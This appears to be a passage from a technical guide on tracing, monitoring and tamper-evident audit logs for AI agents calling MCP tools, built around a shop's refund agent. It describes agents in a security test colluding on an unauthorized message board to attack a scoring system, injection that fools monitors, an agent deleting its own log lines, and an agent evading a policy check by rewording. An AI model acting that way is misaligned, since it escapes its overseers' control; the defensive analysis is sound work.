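The MCP project recommends the OpenTelemetry standard in place of its own logging feature. OpenTelemetry can join the records of the host, the refund server and any gateway between them. The joined record of one task is a *trace*, and each timed step in it is a *span*. A span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, a list of named values called *attributes*, and usually the identifier of its parent, the step that led to it. Each program sends its spans to a tracing service, which uses the identifiers to assemble the trace.

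This works much better if the programs use the same attribute names. If the shop's host recorded the tool's name as `tool` and the refund server recorded it as `function`, an engineer would have to know both names to find every refund. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes *semantic conventions*, which define standard names and when to use them. It has one set for generative AI and another for MCP.

### The refund as a trace

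Three of the generative AI spans matter most for tool calls:

- `invoke_agent` covers the agent's work on one request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives it attributes for the agent's name and version, the model and the conversation.
- `chat` covers one call to the model. Its attributes can include the model that answered, the amount of text it processed and why it stopped.
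- `execute_tool` covers one run of a tool, with the tool's name, an identifier for the call and the type of error if the run failed.

These spans can record which model requested the refund and which conversation the request belongs to. MCP's messages have no standard field for either.

The MCP conventions add attributes such as `mcp.method.name`, which is `tools/call` for a call to a refund tool. For the tool's name, they reuse `gen_ai.tool.name` from the generative AI conventions. OpenObserve, a vendor of tracing software, warns developers to use that attribute instead of `mcp.tool.name`, which the standard doesn't define.

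Suppose the refund server asks the employee to confirm the refund, so that the client sends the call twice. With invented timings, the trace might look like this:

```text
span                               program     start     length
invoke_agent support-agent         host        0.00 s   41.90 s
├─ chat example-model              host        0.05 s    2.05 s
├─ execute_tool refund_order       host        2.12 s   38.14 s
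│  ├─ tools/call refund_order      client      2.13 s    0.18 s
│  │  └─ tools/call refund_order   server      2.16 s    0.12 s
│  └─ tools/call refund_order      client     39.30 s    0.95 s
│     └─ tools/call refund_order   server     39.33 s    0.88 s
│        └─ POST (payment)         server     39.40 s    0.75 s
└─ chat example-model              host       40.29 s    1.56 s
```

The tool took 38 seconds, but the payment took less than one. The question was on the employee's screen for the 37 seconds between the two client requests. The trace has no span for her decision, so an engineer who didn't know about the approval step might conclude the host had frozen.

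OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page still lists `elicitation/create`, the separate request that used to carry such questions. The questions now travel inside the server's response, so software that creates one span per request won't create a span for them. The page also lists `logging/setLevel` and `mcp.session.id`, which the July revision also made obsolete.

The client's and server's spans end up in one trace because of the `traceparent` field in the request's `_meta` block. In the refund message shown earlier, the field contained this value:

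```text
00-7d1f4c02a9b84e6fb3305c9ae1d27f88-3c5e90b17ad2f846-01
```

The final `01` means that the client is recording the trace. When the server receives the call, it creates a span with a new identifier, copies the long trace identifier and records the client's span, `3c5e90b17ad2f846`, as the parent. The tracing service can then place the server's span under the client's, even if the server's clock is a few seconds fast.

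This works only if the server reads the field. A server that ignores it starts a separate trace, so the shop sees its own request but not the payment that followed. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds the field to outgoing calls through a public setting in MCP's Python package. To read the field on the server, Strands has to modify private parts of the package's 1.x versions. The 2.x versions pass the field on automatically.

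A gateway can also add a span to the trace. A design document from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, shows a gateway refusing a call to `delete_customer_data`. The gateway's span records the tool's name, the HTTP status 403 and the error type `PermissionDeniedError`. It has the same trace identifier as the agent's span, so an engineer who starts from the agent's failed call can find which program refused it.

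Searching such traces by operation name can overcount refunds. *Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions* (2026), a proposed change to an MCP library on GitHub, would give `tools/call` spans the operation name `execute_tool`. If the shop's host, client and server all named their spans this way, a search for `execute_tool` would find five spans for the single refund above. The shop should count the payment spans instead.

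### Names that still change

OpenTelemetry has not declared either set of conventions stable. Its *Moved* notice directs readers from the old pages to a separate repository, which it created on 5 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the formal move to June, with version 1.42.0 of the core conventions. On 21 August, the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release.

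The names have changed often. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including the addition of the MCP conventions in 1.39. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, the attribute for the model's provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

Old names also persist by design, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* specifies that libraries that used version 1.36 or earlier SHOULD keep producing them unless a developer opts in to the new ones. This protects existing dashboards, but a company with several libraries may have both old and new names in its traces. An alarm that searches for only one version will then miss part of the traffic without warning, so the company should test its alarms whenever it updates a library.

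### What the standard leaves out by default

A standard trace of the refund doesn't include the amount. This table lists the main attributes from the `execute_tool` section of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Attribute | Value for the refund | When to record it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Always |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `refund_order` | Recommended |
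| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_8f2a` | Recommended if available |
| `error.type` | For example, `timeout` | Required if the call fails |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The order number and the amount | Only if the developer opts in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | For example, the refund number | Only if the developer opts in |

Libraries also SHOULD NOT record the model's instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they can be large and sensitive. When size or privacy is a concern in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference on the span. The shop could then let engineers see how long refunds take without giving them access to customers' complaints.

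A developer who opts in and then wants to hide the amounts has to check several spans. In the standard format for chat history, the model's output includes its tool calls with their arguments, and the next model input repeats them. The 180.00 could therefore appear in the first `chat` span, the `execute_tool` span and the second `chat` span.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes as they stood at the move, and none of them records that a person approved a tool call. TinyFish, a company that writes about agents in its newsletter, notes the same gap and adds that nothing links an approval to the action it authorized. It argues that the conventions are written for people looking for bugs. That seems right, and it explains why they cover token counts in detail but not permission.

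The shop can fill the gap itself by creating a span for the 37 seconds and attaching its own attributes, such as the employee's account and her decision. Some products already have something similar. Wang, writing for the software company TrueFoundry, says its agent runtime emits events for approvals. But another company's tracing tools won't be able to interpret these private attribute and event names.

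### Why a trace is not an audit trail

An engineer can find out why refunds are slow from a small sample of traces, but an accountant looking into a particular refund needs the trace of that refund, which may not exist.

To save money, companies often keep only a random sample of their traces, and the software typically selects which to keep as each trace starts. If the shop keeps 10 percent, about 270 of every 300 daily refunds will have no saved trace.

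The same 10 percent sample can still reliably reveal a common fault. Suppose the agent refunds forty orders twice, and each order has its own trace. The chance that the sample misses all forty is 0.9 to the 40th power, or about 1.5 percent. The shop would almost certainly see the fault, but it would probably have no trace of any particular customer's refunds.

The shop could instead wait until each trace is complete and keep every one that contains a refund. It can't decide at the start, because the `invoke_agent` span begins before the model has chosen a tool. Waiting takes more memory, since a program has to hold the spans until then, but sampling won't drop any refund traces.

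Spans can also get lost before they reach the tracing service, because programs usually collect them in memory and send them in batches. If the refund server crashes after paying but before sending its batch, the span for that refund is lost. Builders generally don't want a broken tracing service to stop the shop from working, so refunds continue during an outage. An auditor who finds no span therefore can't tell whether the refund never happened or its span was lost.

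Without tamper-evident storage, an administrator can also edit or delete spans. Short retention may remove them before a dispute arises, as with the model providers' records.

### Which instruction did the agent act on?

Even a complete set of traces may not show on whose instructions the agent acted. Suppose one employee tells the shop's agent to deal with broken cups, and another tells it to clear old complaints. The agent uses one account for both jobs and leaves this log:

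```text
14:02  trace A  get_order     A-1041
14:03  trace B  get_order     A-0988
14:04  trace A  refund_order  A-1041
14:05  trace B  send_email    A-0988
14:06  trace B  refund_order  A-0988
14:07  trace A  send_email    A-1041
```

The log doesn't show which employee's job led to which of the six actions. The first employee's job might have led to everything in trace A and the second's to everything in trace B, but the first might equally have led to both refunds and the second to everything else. If each job led to at least one action, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide them, all consistent with the same log.

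Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, call each such grant of authority a *delegation*. They describe ordinary records as a set of events *E*, the causal links between them and the attributes of each event. These records don't include *R*<sub>auth</sub>, the relation that assigns each event to a delegation. Different versions of *R*<sub>auth</sub> can produce identical records, so nobody can recover the right one from them alone.

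The proof assumes that no attribute identifies the delegation, which makes the conclusion close to true by definition. The assumption would not hold if the shop gave the agent a separate access token for each job and logged the token's identifier. The useful part of the paper is its account of what such an identifier needs to be reliable.

Mishra and Sharad put a gateway in front of the tools. It creates an identifier for each delegation, ties it to a signed-in person or service and adds it to the record of every call. For the refund, the record might look like this:

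```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:48Z",
  "event_id": "ev_3302",
  "delegation_id": "del_0417",
  "delegation_parent_id": "del_0391",
  "principal": { "user_id": "employee_12" },
  "agent": { "agent_id": "support-agent" },
  "tool": { "name": "refund_order" },
  "action": { "semantic": "invoke" }
}
```

When one agent gives part of a job to another, the second agent may run on another system with its own traces. The parent identifier lets an auditor follow that agent's refunds back to the employee who started the job. The `action` field uses a small shared vocabulary (read, write, share and invoke), so one search can cover many tools. If the gateway doesn't know which delegation a call belongs to, it records "unknown" instead of leaving the field out.

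Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to measure how poorly ordinary records perform without this. One workflow ran lookups in parallel, another used several agents, and a third retried failed steps. Only 60 to 80 percent of the events had trace identifiers, depending on the tool. The simulation compared three ways of guessing which events belonged together: by trace, by time, and by a combination of trace, time, user, agent and tool.

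The table gives the median share of a delegation's events that each method recovered, with the fifth percentile in brackets. The last column gives the median number of unconnected pieces the traces split a delegation into.

| Workflow | By trace | By time | Combined | Unconnected pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lookups | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) | 35 |
| Several agents | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 1 |
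| Retries | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) | 55 |

Traces alone were nearly useless for two of the three workflows. The combined method scored 100 percent, but this measure doesn't penalize including events from other delegations, so putting every event into one group would also score 100 percent. The paper's other measure is the number of groupings that fit the records. For the combined method, the median was 1,543 for parallel lookups and 107,718 for several agents.

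The numbers above come from the paper's results table, which is inconsistent with its text. The count of 10,856 and the low of 79 percent are both listed under grouping by time in the table, but the text gives the first for grouping by trace and the second for the combined method.

The delegation identifier scored 100 percent with exactly one possible grouping, but Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this result is "by construction". The gateway that assigned the identifiers also supplied the correct answers. The score also covers only calls that the gateway saw, and each call in the simulation had an 80 percent chance of passing through it. The experiment is therefore evidence of how badly the guessing methods do, but it doesn't test how well the gateway would work in a real company.

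The extra fields seem to add little overhead. In a separate test with about 70,000 events from real tool calls, they added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds for 95 percent of calls. Typical questions took 1 to 3 search steps instead of 5 to 14. Both authors work for Splunk, a Cisco-owned company that sells log search software, so an independent test would be useful.

A record can link a refund to the employee whose instruction authorized the job, but it can't show whether she would have approved that refund. If a customer's message tricks the agent into paying someone else, the record will still list the payment under her delegation.

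### Rules, statistics and models as monitors

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as the shop's alert after ten refunds in an hour or a rule that no refund may exceed the customer's payment. These rules are predictable and take little compute, and an engineer can explain every alarm. But they catch only problems that someone anticipated.

Rules that depend on earlier events are more useful but need better records. The shop might want an alarm for any refund above 500.00 without a supervisor's approval in the previous hour. To apply that rule, a monitor needs a record of the approval and the times of both the approval and the refund. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor for such rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do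 little more than flag risky types of action.

In the same study, attackers could get past a simple check on where information came from by planting a single line of text, which worked in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The check worked again once the monitor matched each tool result to a call the agent had made. In the shop, a customer could paste a fake order record into a complaint, and a monitor that searched the text for such records might accept it as genuine.

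Delegation identifiers would allow another kind of rule. Mishra and Sharad propose listing the kinds of tool, action and data that appear under one delegation, and raising an alarm when a serious new kind appears without new permission. In their example, an employee asks an agent to summarize quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales file, as expected, but then reads a salary table and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. Each action might look normal in its own log. Mishra and Sharad's experiments don't measure how many real problems this rule would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

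Statistical alarms compare current activity with what is normal. OpenObserve describes a component that turns spans into counts, error rates and durations for each tool, without changes to the tools. If the shop's 300 daily refunds, an average of 12.5 an hour, arrived independently and at a constant rate, an alarm set at 24 or more in an hour would go off by chance about once every 17 days. In practice, refunds vary by time of day, so the shop would need different limits for day and night.

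The shop should also calculate these counts before discarding any traces. If it keeps a tenth of the traces and counts only those, eighty refunds in one night look like eight.

A second language model that reads the complaint along with the tool call could catch the full refund for one broken cup, which fixed rules and statistics will miss. It could also review a whole sequence of actions and notice that a customer's message had led the agent to look up someone else's address.

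But the reviewing model reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so a customer could write instructions for it too. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which a model only extracts facts and ordinary code makes the decision. The model would report that one cup out of six was broken, and the code would calculate a refund of 30.00 and reject one of 180.00. A customer couldn't change the rule, but could still trick the model into reporting six broken cups.

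There is little evidence from live deployments. OpenAI credits the alarm with helping it warn New South Wales quickly. That is a documented success, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often the alarm misses something or goes off for no reason. Someone also has to act on an alarm in time. TinyFish cites a 2026 paper in which a dashboard-only approach prevented just 27.1 percent of violations.

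### What investigators could reconstruct at Hugging Face

Detailed records can help investigators establish what happened after monitoring has failed, as METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test in July. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

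METR was more cautious about the agents' motives. It said the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Investigators could count the messages, but they had to infer motives from what the agents wrote and did.

Ordinary traces would have been of little help in following this attack. When one agent posts a message and another reads it, no `traceparent` value passes between them unless someone builds the board to carry it. A tracing service would probably show about 1,200 separate traces. The text of the messages connects them, but OpenTelemetry's conventions leave that text out by default.

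The total also averages only about 58 messages and files per agent, which might not trigger a statistical alarm that watches each agent separately. A fixed rule against any messages between agents would have been better here, because the agents were supposed to be isolated. It would have raised an alarm at the first message, if the monitor could see the board.

### Finding the step that went wrong

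Once someone notices a failure, an engineer has to find its cause, which may be many steps earlier. Researchers have tested whether language models can find the cause from logs of failed tasks. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures by groups of agents, the best of the first three methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2 percent of cases, though this isn't a good estimate of what current models can do. Shah and Kathrotia also report that models able to read very long texts did poorly on TRAIL, a collection of traces in which people had marked the errors.

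Better models won't help find the source of an error if the log omits the faulty step. Suppose the shop instructs its agent to refund only the damaged items. After a long conversation, the host replaces the older messages with a summary to save space, and the summary leaves out this instruction. The model then requests a full refund. The log of tool calls shows the wrong amount but not the summary that caused the error.

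This sort of loss appears to be common. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept an average of only 17 percent of the users' constraints. Shah and Kathrotia also cite evidence that even a complete log of the messages can mislead an investigator, because some servers that run models keep intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. In 25 of 63 audited cases, calculations left over from a cancelled attempt changed a later decision, although the cancelled text was no longer in the request.

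Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the software around the model to write a record whenever information moves, for instance into a summary, into long-term memory or to another agent. Each record would include the time, the source of the information, the person responsible and a fingerprint of the input and output. For an action, the record would also include the approval's identifier and how many times the agent had already used it. The software could send these records as ordinary spans.

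They tested the idea on 240 runs with planted faults, and report that the extra records revealed causes and violations that did not show up in logs of tool calls alone. Planting the faults made it possible to check the answers, but researchers can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about, so the results may not apply to unexpected failures.

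## How is an audit trail built that can serve as evidence?

When a customer's bank disputes a refund, a trace may not resolve the dispute, because the shop may have discarded or edited the trace of that refund. Useful evidence has to include the refund, show who authorized it and reveal any later changes. No single program in the refund's path can provide all of this, so a builder first has to decide where to write the log.

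### Where to record the refund

| Place | What it sees | What bypasses it | Who could alter its log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host code or a hook in the host | The conversation, the model, refused calls and the employee's decision | Tools that a model provider runs, and whatever a program does after a tool starts it | The shop's administrators, and the agent if it can write to the host's files |
| Wrapper around the tool's function | The arguments the function receives, and its result or error | Code that contacts the payment service directly | Whoever runs the program that contains the function |
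| Gateway | The messages that clients and servers send through it | Local servers, shell commands and direct connections | The gateway's operator |
| MCP server | The arguments, the account behind the token and its own payment request | Any other program with a key to the payment service | The server's operator, which may be another company |
| Operating system | The programs that start and the files they use, and with some tools their network traffic | Activity on other machines | Anyone with full control of the machine |
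| Payment service | Every refund it pays, whichever program requests it | Refunds by another route, such as a bank transfer | The payment company |

A *hook* is a point where a program runs code that a developer has added. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a design for the software around an agent, uses a hook to check each tool call and can reject the call before the tool runs. It also puts a proxy between the agent and the model's API, partly to catch tool-call requests that get past the hook. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of such controls, warns that checks on tool calls inside an agent framework may miss some of the ways a program can act.

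Suppose, for example, that a developer has given the shop's agent a shell tool that runs commands on the host's machine. The model requests `python refund.py A-1041 180.00`, and the script reads the payment key from a file and contacts the payment service directly. No MCP message leaves the host, so the gateway records nothing. If the hook covers the shell tool, the host's log contains the command but not what the script did.

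The operating system can record more of what happens afterward. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that uses eBPF, a way to run small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel. The recorder marks the agent's process, then passes the mark to every program that process starts, every file those programs write and every program that later reads those files. If the agent wrote a script and a nightly job ran it, the mark would connect the job to the agent. In a controlled test, the recorder reconstructed such a chain, which the application's own trace had missed. It slowed the test workloads by 0.2 to 3.5 percent.

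System-level records have the opposite weakness to application traces. *AgentSight* (2025) points out that tools that monitor system calls can't distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one, because they don't capture the agent's intent. Agent-Warden covers only processes and ordinary files, so it would show that `refund.py` ran but not that the shop lost 180.00. It also assumes the agent hasn't taken control of the kernel.

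The refund server can't record the customer's original request because MCP doesn't send it the conversation. The tool's author could add a `reason` argument, and the model might fill it with "all six cups arrived broken". The server would then have the model's version of the complaint, which the model may have gotten wrong.

For the shop, I would not rely on fewer than two of these places.

The host's log contains the complaint and the approval, while the payment service's statement lists every refund and can't be altered by the shop. The host can give each call an identifier, which the server can pass to the payment service as a reference, so an accountant can match the two records. A gateway helps when a company has many hosts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents on Kubernetes in which the gateway logs every call with its decision and trace identifier.

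An organization should send each log entry directly to a machine that the agent can't change. Otherwise, an agent with a shell tool could delete the line that records its own command.

### What an entry contains

Just before the host sends the refund call, it could write this entry:

```json
{
  "entry": "before",
  "call_id": "c_7Qm2",
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:47Z",
  "user": "customer_3307",
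  "agent": "support-agent 1.0",
  "model": "example-model-2026-08",
  "tool": "refund_order",
  "tool_definition": "sha256:4be1...",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1041", "amount": "180.00" },
  "policy": { "version": "refunds-14", "decision": "ask" },
  "approver": "employee_12",
  "previous_step": "c_7Qm1",
  "previous_hash": "9f0c..."
}
```

When the response arrives, it adds a shorter one:

```json
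{
  "entry": "after",
  "call_id": "c_7Qm2",
  "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:48Z",
  "result": "refunded",
  "payment_reference": "rf_88120",
  "previous_hash": "b37a..."
}
```

The `user` is the customer whose message led to the refund, and the `approver` is the employee who allowed it. The `tool_definition` field holds a digest of the tool's description and argument schema, so an auditor can see whether the definition changed between two refunds. The policy version matters because the shop may later change its rules, and an auditor has to judge the refund by the rules in force at the time.

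`previous_step` points to the order lookup that led to this refund, while `previous_hash` covers the entry directly above in the log, which may concern another customer.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, defines an audit entry that lacks information an auditor needs. The entry includes the time, agent, tool, parameters, decision and reason, with an optional approval status, but has no field for the user, the approver's name, the model version or the result. The gateway records its checks on responses separately, and the draft doesn't require an identifier that connects these checks to the calls. If one agent requests two refunds at the same moment, an auditor may be unable to match each response to its call.

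The same draft shows why "approved" and "allowed" need separate fields. Its gateway requests approval before it checks the agent's rate limit, so it might still refuse a refund that an employee has just approved.

Another part of the draft defines a server-side record with a call identifier, a start time and a completion time. But by default the server keeps only the latest 1,000 calls, so with 300 refunds a day, the shop would lose each record after just over three days.

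*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a fuller record that separates the action the model proposed from the action the software carried out. The two can differ, for example when the shop's code fills in the order number itself. The record also includes the documents the agent had read, the prompt the approver saw and the versions of the code. It leaves out the model's reasoning, which varies between providers and which their contracts may forbid customers to log.

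Named fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in an artificial log and looked for the policy check that had evaluated it. A text search returned 79 matches, of which one was correct. A search on the right field returned only that match. They chose the questions themselves and compared their system only with plain logging, so the gap may be smaller against a mature product.

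A builder can choose the fields by starting from the rules the shop may have to prove it followed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a rule is checked against a log, either the system complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell. If the log has no field for something the rule depends on, nobody can tell, however many entries there are. To check the shop's rule that a supervisor must approve refunds above 500.00, an auditor needs the amount, the approver and the approver's role at the time. The entry above lacks the role, so the shop would have to add it or keep a dated list of supervisors.

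### Why write an entry before and another after?

If the host wrote its only entry after the refund, a crash between the refund and the entry would leave a payment with no record. If it wrote only beforehand, nobody could tell from the log whether the refund went through.

The host has to store the first entry safely before it sends the call, and hold the refund if it can't. Refunds therefore stop when the log fails, whereas builders usually let work continue when a tracing service fails. If a call only reads an order's status, the shop may prefer to continue without a record.

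Suppose the log shows this:

```text
14:02:47  before  c_7Qm2  refund_order  A-1041  180.00
14:02:48  after   c_7Qm2  refunded      rf_88120
14:05:10  before  c_9Tb4  refund_order  A-0988   30.00
14:05:31  host restarted
```

The unmatched entry for order A-0988 means the outcome is unknown. The host may have crashed before it sent the call, or the payment service may have paid while the host was down. The host should look up `c_9Tb4` with the payment service and then write the missing entry, with the current time and a note that it reconstructed the result. An alarm for any first entry still unmatched after five minutes would alert someone to such cases.

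The host sends a call only after writing a "before" entry, so an "after" entry without one indicates a fault in the host or a deletion.

The audit trail also needs entries for refused calls. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log that records only the final email can't show whether the agent worked normally or evaded the rule. The shop would face the same question if its agent requested 150.00 right after an employee had refused 180.00.

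### How a hash chain reveals a change

A *tamper-evident* log lets an auditor detect that an entry was changed, though it doesn't prevent the change. It usually uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into a 256-bit digest, or *hash*. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with that hash.

In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

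h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>i</sub>)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose the log has four entries, and someone changes the amount in entry 2 from 180.00 to 30.00. An auditor recomputes the hashes from the top. The values below are invented and shortened:

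```text
entry  content                       stored  recomputed
1      get_order     A-1041          3a91    3a91
2      refund_order  A-1041   30.00  c07e    71f6
3      send_email    A-1041          58bd    0d42
4      get_order     A-0988          e214    9b30
```

The first mismatch is at entry 2, where the change occurred. If the attacker replaces the stored `c07e` with `71f6`, entry 2 passes, but the mismatch moves to entry 3, because entry 3's stored hash covers `c07e`. To hide the change, the attacker has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end.

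An operator with write access to the whole log can rewrite it and produce a new, consistent hash chain, because the hash function uses no secret. The Flight Recorder prototype takes about 48 microseconds per entry. At that speed, an operator could rewrite a million entries in under a minute.

But it would end in `9b30`. If the shop had emailed `e214` to its outside accountant that evening, the accountant could show that somebody had since changed the log. One saved hash protects all the entries before it, but the shop could still rewrite anything it had added since the last email. The saved hash also exposes missing entries at the end of the log. Without it, an operator could remove entries 3 and 4 and leave a shorter chain that passes every check.

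Signatures alone don't solve this problem, because if the shop holds the signing key, it can sign the rewritten log as well. A signature does let an outsider check that the shop's system produced the log, and Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest, followed by hash-chained, append-only and unprotected logs.

A hash chain can also raise false alarms if programs write the same entry differently. In JSON, `180.0` and `180.00` are the same number but different bytes, so they give different hashes. The entry above therefore stores the amount as text. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format with strict rules for field order and number format.

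### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To prove to the customer's bank that entry 2 belongs to the chain ending in `e214`, the shop would have to hand over entries 3 and 4 too, although entry 4 concerns another customer. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The shop hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the *root*, remains. With four entries and a<sub>i</sub> = H(r<sub>i</sub>), the root is:

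H( H(a<sub>1</sub> ‖ a<sub>2</sub>) ‖ H(a<sub>3</sub> ‖ a<sub>4</sub>) )

The shop gives entry 2 to the bank, along with two hashes, a<sub>1</sub> and H(a<sub>3</sub> ‖ a<sub>4</sub>). The bank can then compute the root and compare it with the one the accountant received. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes.

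The Flight Recorder combines both methods. It chains the entries, builds a tree from every 100 of them, chains the roots and publishes the result on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten positions:

| Type of tampering | Chain only | Chain and tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
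| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90 percent figures depend on which ten positions were chosen. In this prototype, each entry stores only the hash of the one before it, so no stored hash covers the final entry, which was one of the ten. The last row matters most in a dispute, because an operator who rewrites the whole log produces a second version that is also consistent. Only a record held outside the log exposed the rewrite.

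An audit trail seldom needs a blockchain to serve as evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits, and a time-stamping service or public log enough when both sides have agreed on one. They see a use for a blockchain when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. They project that 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

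The shop should publish at fixed intervals instead of waiting for 100 entries. The paper assumes one entry per second, which fills a batch in under two minutes. At 300 refunds a day with two entries each, the shop would take four hours to fill a batch, and could rewrite the newest entries until then.

Tamper evidence adds very little delay. The 48 microseconds include writing the log entry itself, and plain logging took about 20 microseconds in the same test. *Governed MCP* (2026), which checks tool calls in the operating system's kernel, reports 0.73 microseconds for its hash-chained record. Checking the calls takes longer than recording them. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a firewall that scans each call, applies the company's rules and writes a signed, chained entry.

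### What neither method can show

A hash chain or Merkle tree can't show that every event was recorded. If `refund.py` pays a customer and no program writes an entry, the log has no gap and every hash is correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest running the recording gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, which would make a bypass harder, but they haven't built this.

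The shop can look for missing entries by comparing its log with a record it doesn't control. If the payment service lists 301 refunds for a day and the log has 300, somebody has to explain the difference. This check doesn't work for actions that leave no outside record, such as the agent reading a customer's address.

The methods protect false entries as well as true ones. If an attacker takes over the host at noon, the hashes can still protect the morning's entries, but the attacker can write false entries from then on.

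### From the model's release to its memory

Even a complete log of refunds may not show why the agent started making mistakes on a particular day. Two designs from 2026 extend the audit trail, one to the decisions people made about the model and the other to the information the agent carried from step to step.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) presents the first of these. The trail covers a model's life from its training data to its deployment and monitoring. Each entry includes the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Approvals, exceptions to the usual controls and formal statements of compliance have their own entries, which include the reason and scope. After a faulty prompt doubled forty refunds, the shop could use the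 trail to look up when the prompt changed and who had authorized the release.

The architecture has three layers. Small programs called *emitters* capture events from training and deployment software, a store links them in a SHA-256 hash chain, and auditors use a set of tools to search and verify the stored events. Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that the architecture fits into existing software. The library records training runs, requests to a deployed model and decisions that people enter at the command line. Its verifier recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

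The paper calls the overhead modest but reports no measurements of it and no test of how well the verifier detects tampering. The library's chain starts from a fixed, public value and uses no key, so anyone who can replace the file can rebuild the chain. The paper suggests signatures and outside time stamps for stronger versions. Nian and colleagues also object that the design follows a model's lifecycle and has no event types for an agent's tool calls, retries or approvals. The shop would need both this design and a log of refunds.

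Shah and Kathrotia's November design would write a record whenever information moves during an agent's run. It defines eight such points and chains the records, each labeled with the information's source and sensitivity. An auditor could trace a wrong refund back to a memory entry, and then to the web page that planted that entry.

Their test used 120 normal runs and 120 with planted faults, 20 each of six types. One type, for instance, reused an old approval after the agent had returned to an earlier state. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages:

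| Log | Faulty runs detected | False alarms in normal runs | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 28 of 120 | 42 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 20 of 120 |
| New records, fixed checks only | 110 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| New records, all checks | 118 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 118 of 120 |

The fixed checks missed cases where a summary paraphrased an instruction and lost its meaning. The links between pieces of information mattered most for finding the cause. Without them, the otherwise complete system identified the faulty step in only 58 runs.

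Running the fixed checks and writing a record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds at seven of the eight points, and 81.6 microseconds at the eighth, where the agent shortened its history. These times exclude checks that need a language model, which would take far longer. Records averaged 524 bytes.

The detection figures probably make the design look better than it is, because Shah and Kathrotia chose both the fields and the faults, and several of the faults involve information that the other logs don't contain. There were no false alarms in 120 runs, but the true rate could still be up to about 2.5 percent, or seven or eight a day for a shop that handles 300 refunds a day. The test covered faults in the agent's behavior, not edits to the log. The design assumes that no attacker controls the host and that the operator doesn't rewrite the store, but the bank in a refund dispute can't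 assume that the operator has left the store unchanged.

### Secrets and personal data

The refund log should include the order number and the amount, but not the access token or the customer's card number, which no auditor needs. The host should remove these values before it computes the hash, because removing them later breaks the hash chain. Listing the arguments to keep for each tool is safer than searching for secrets by pattern, because a new argument, such as the customer's bank account, stays out of the log until somebody adds it to the list.

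Removing too much destroys the evidence. Without the amount, nobody can check the rule about refunds above 500.00. If the shop replaces the arguments with their hash, it can still prove later which values it sent, but the hash doesn't hide values that someone can guess.

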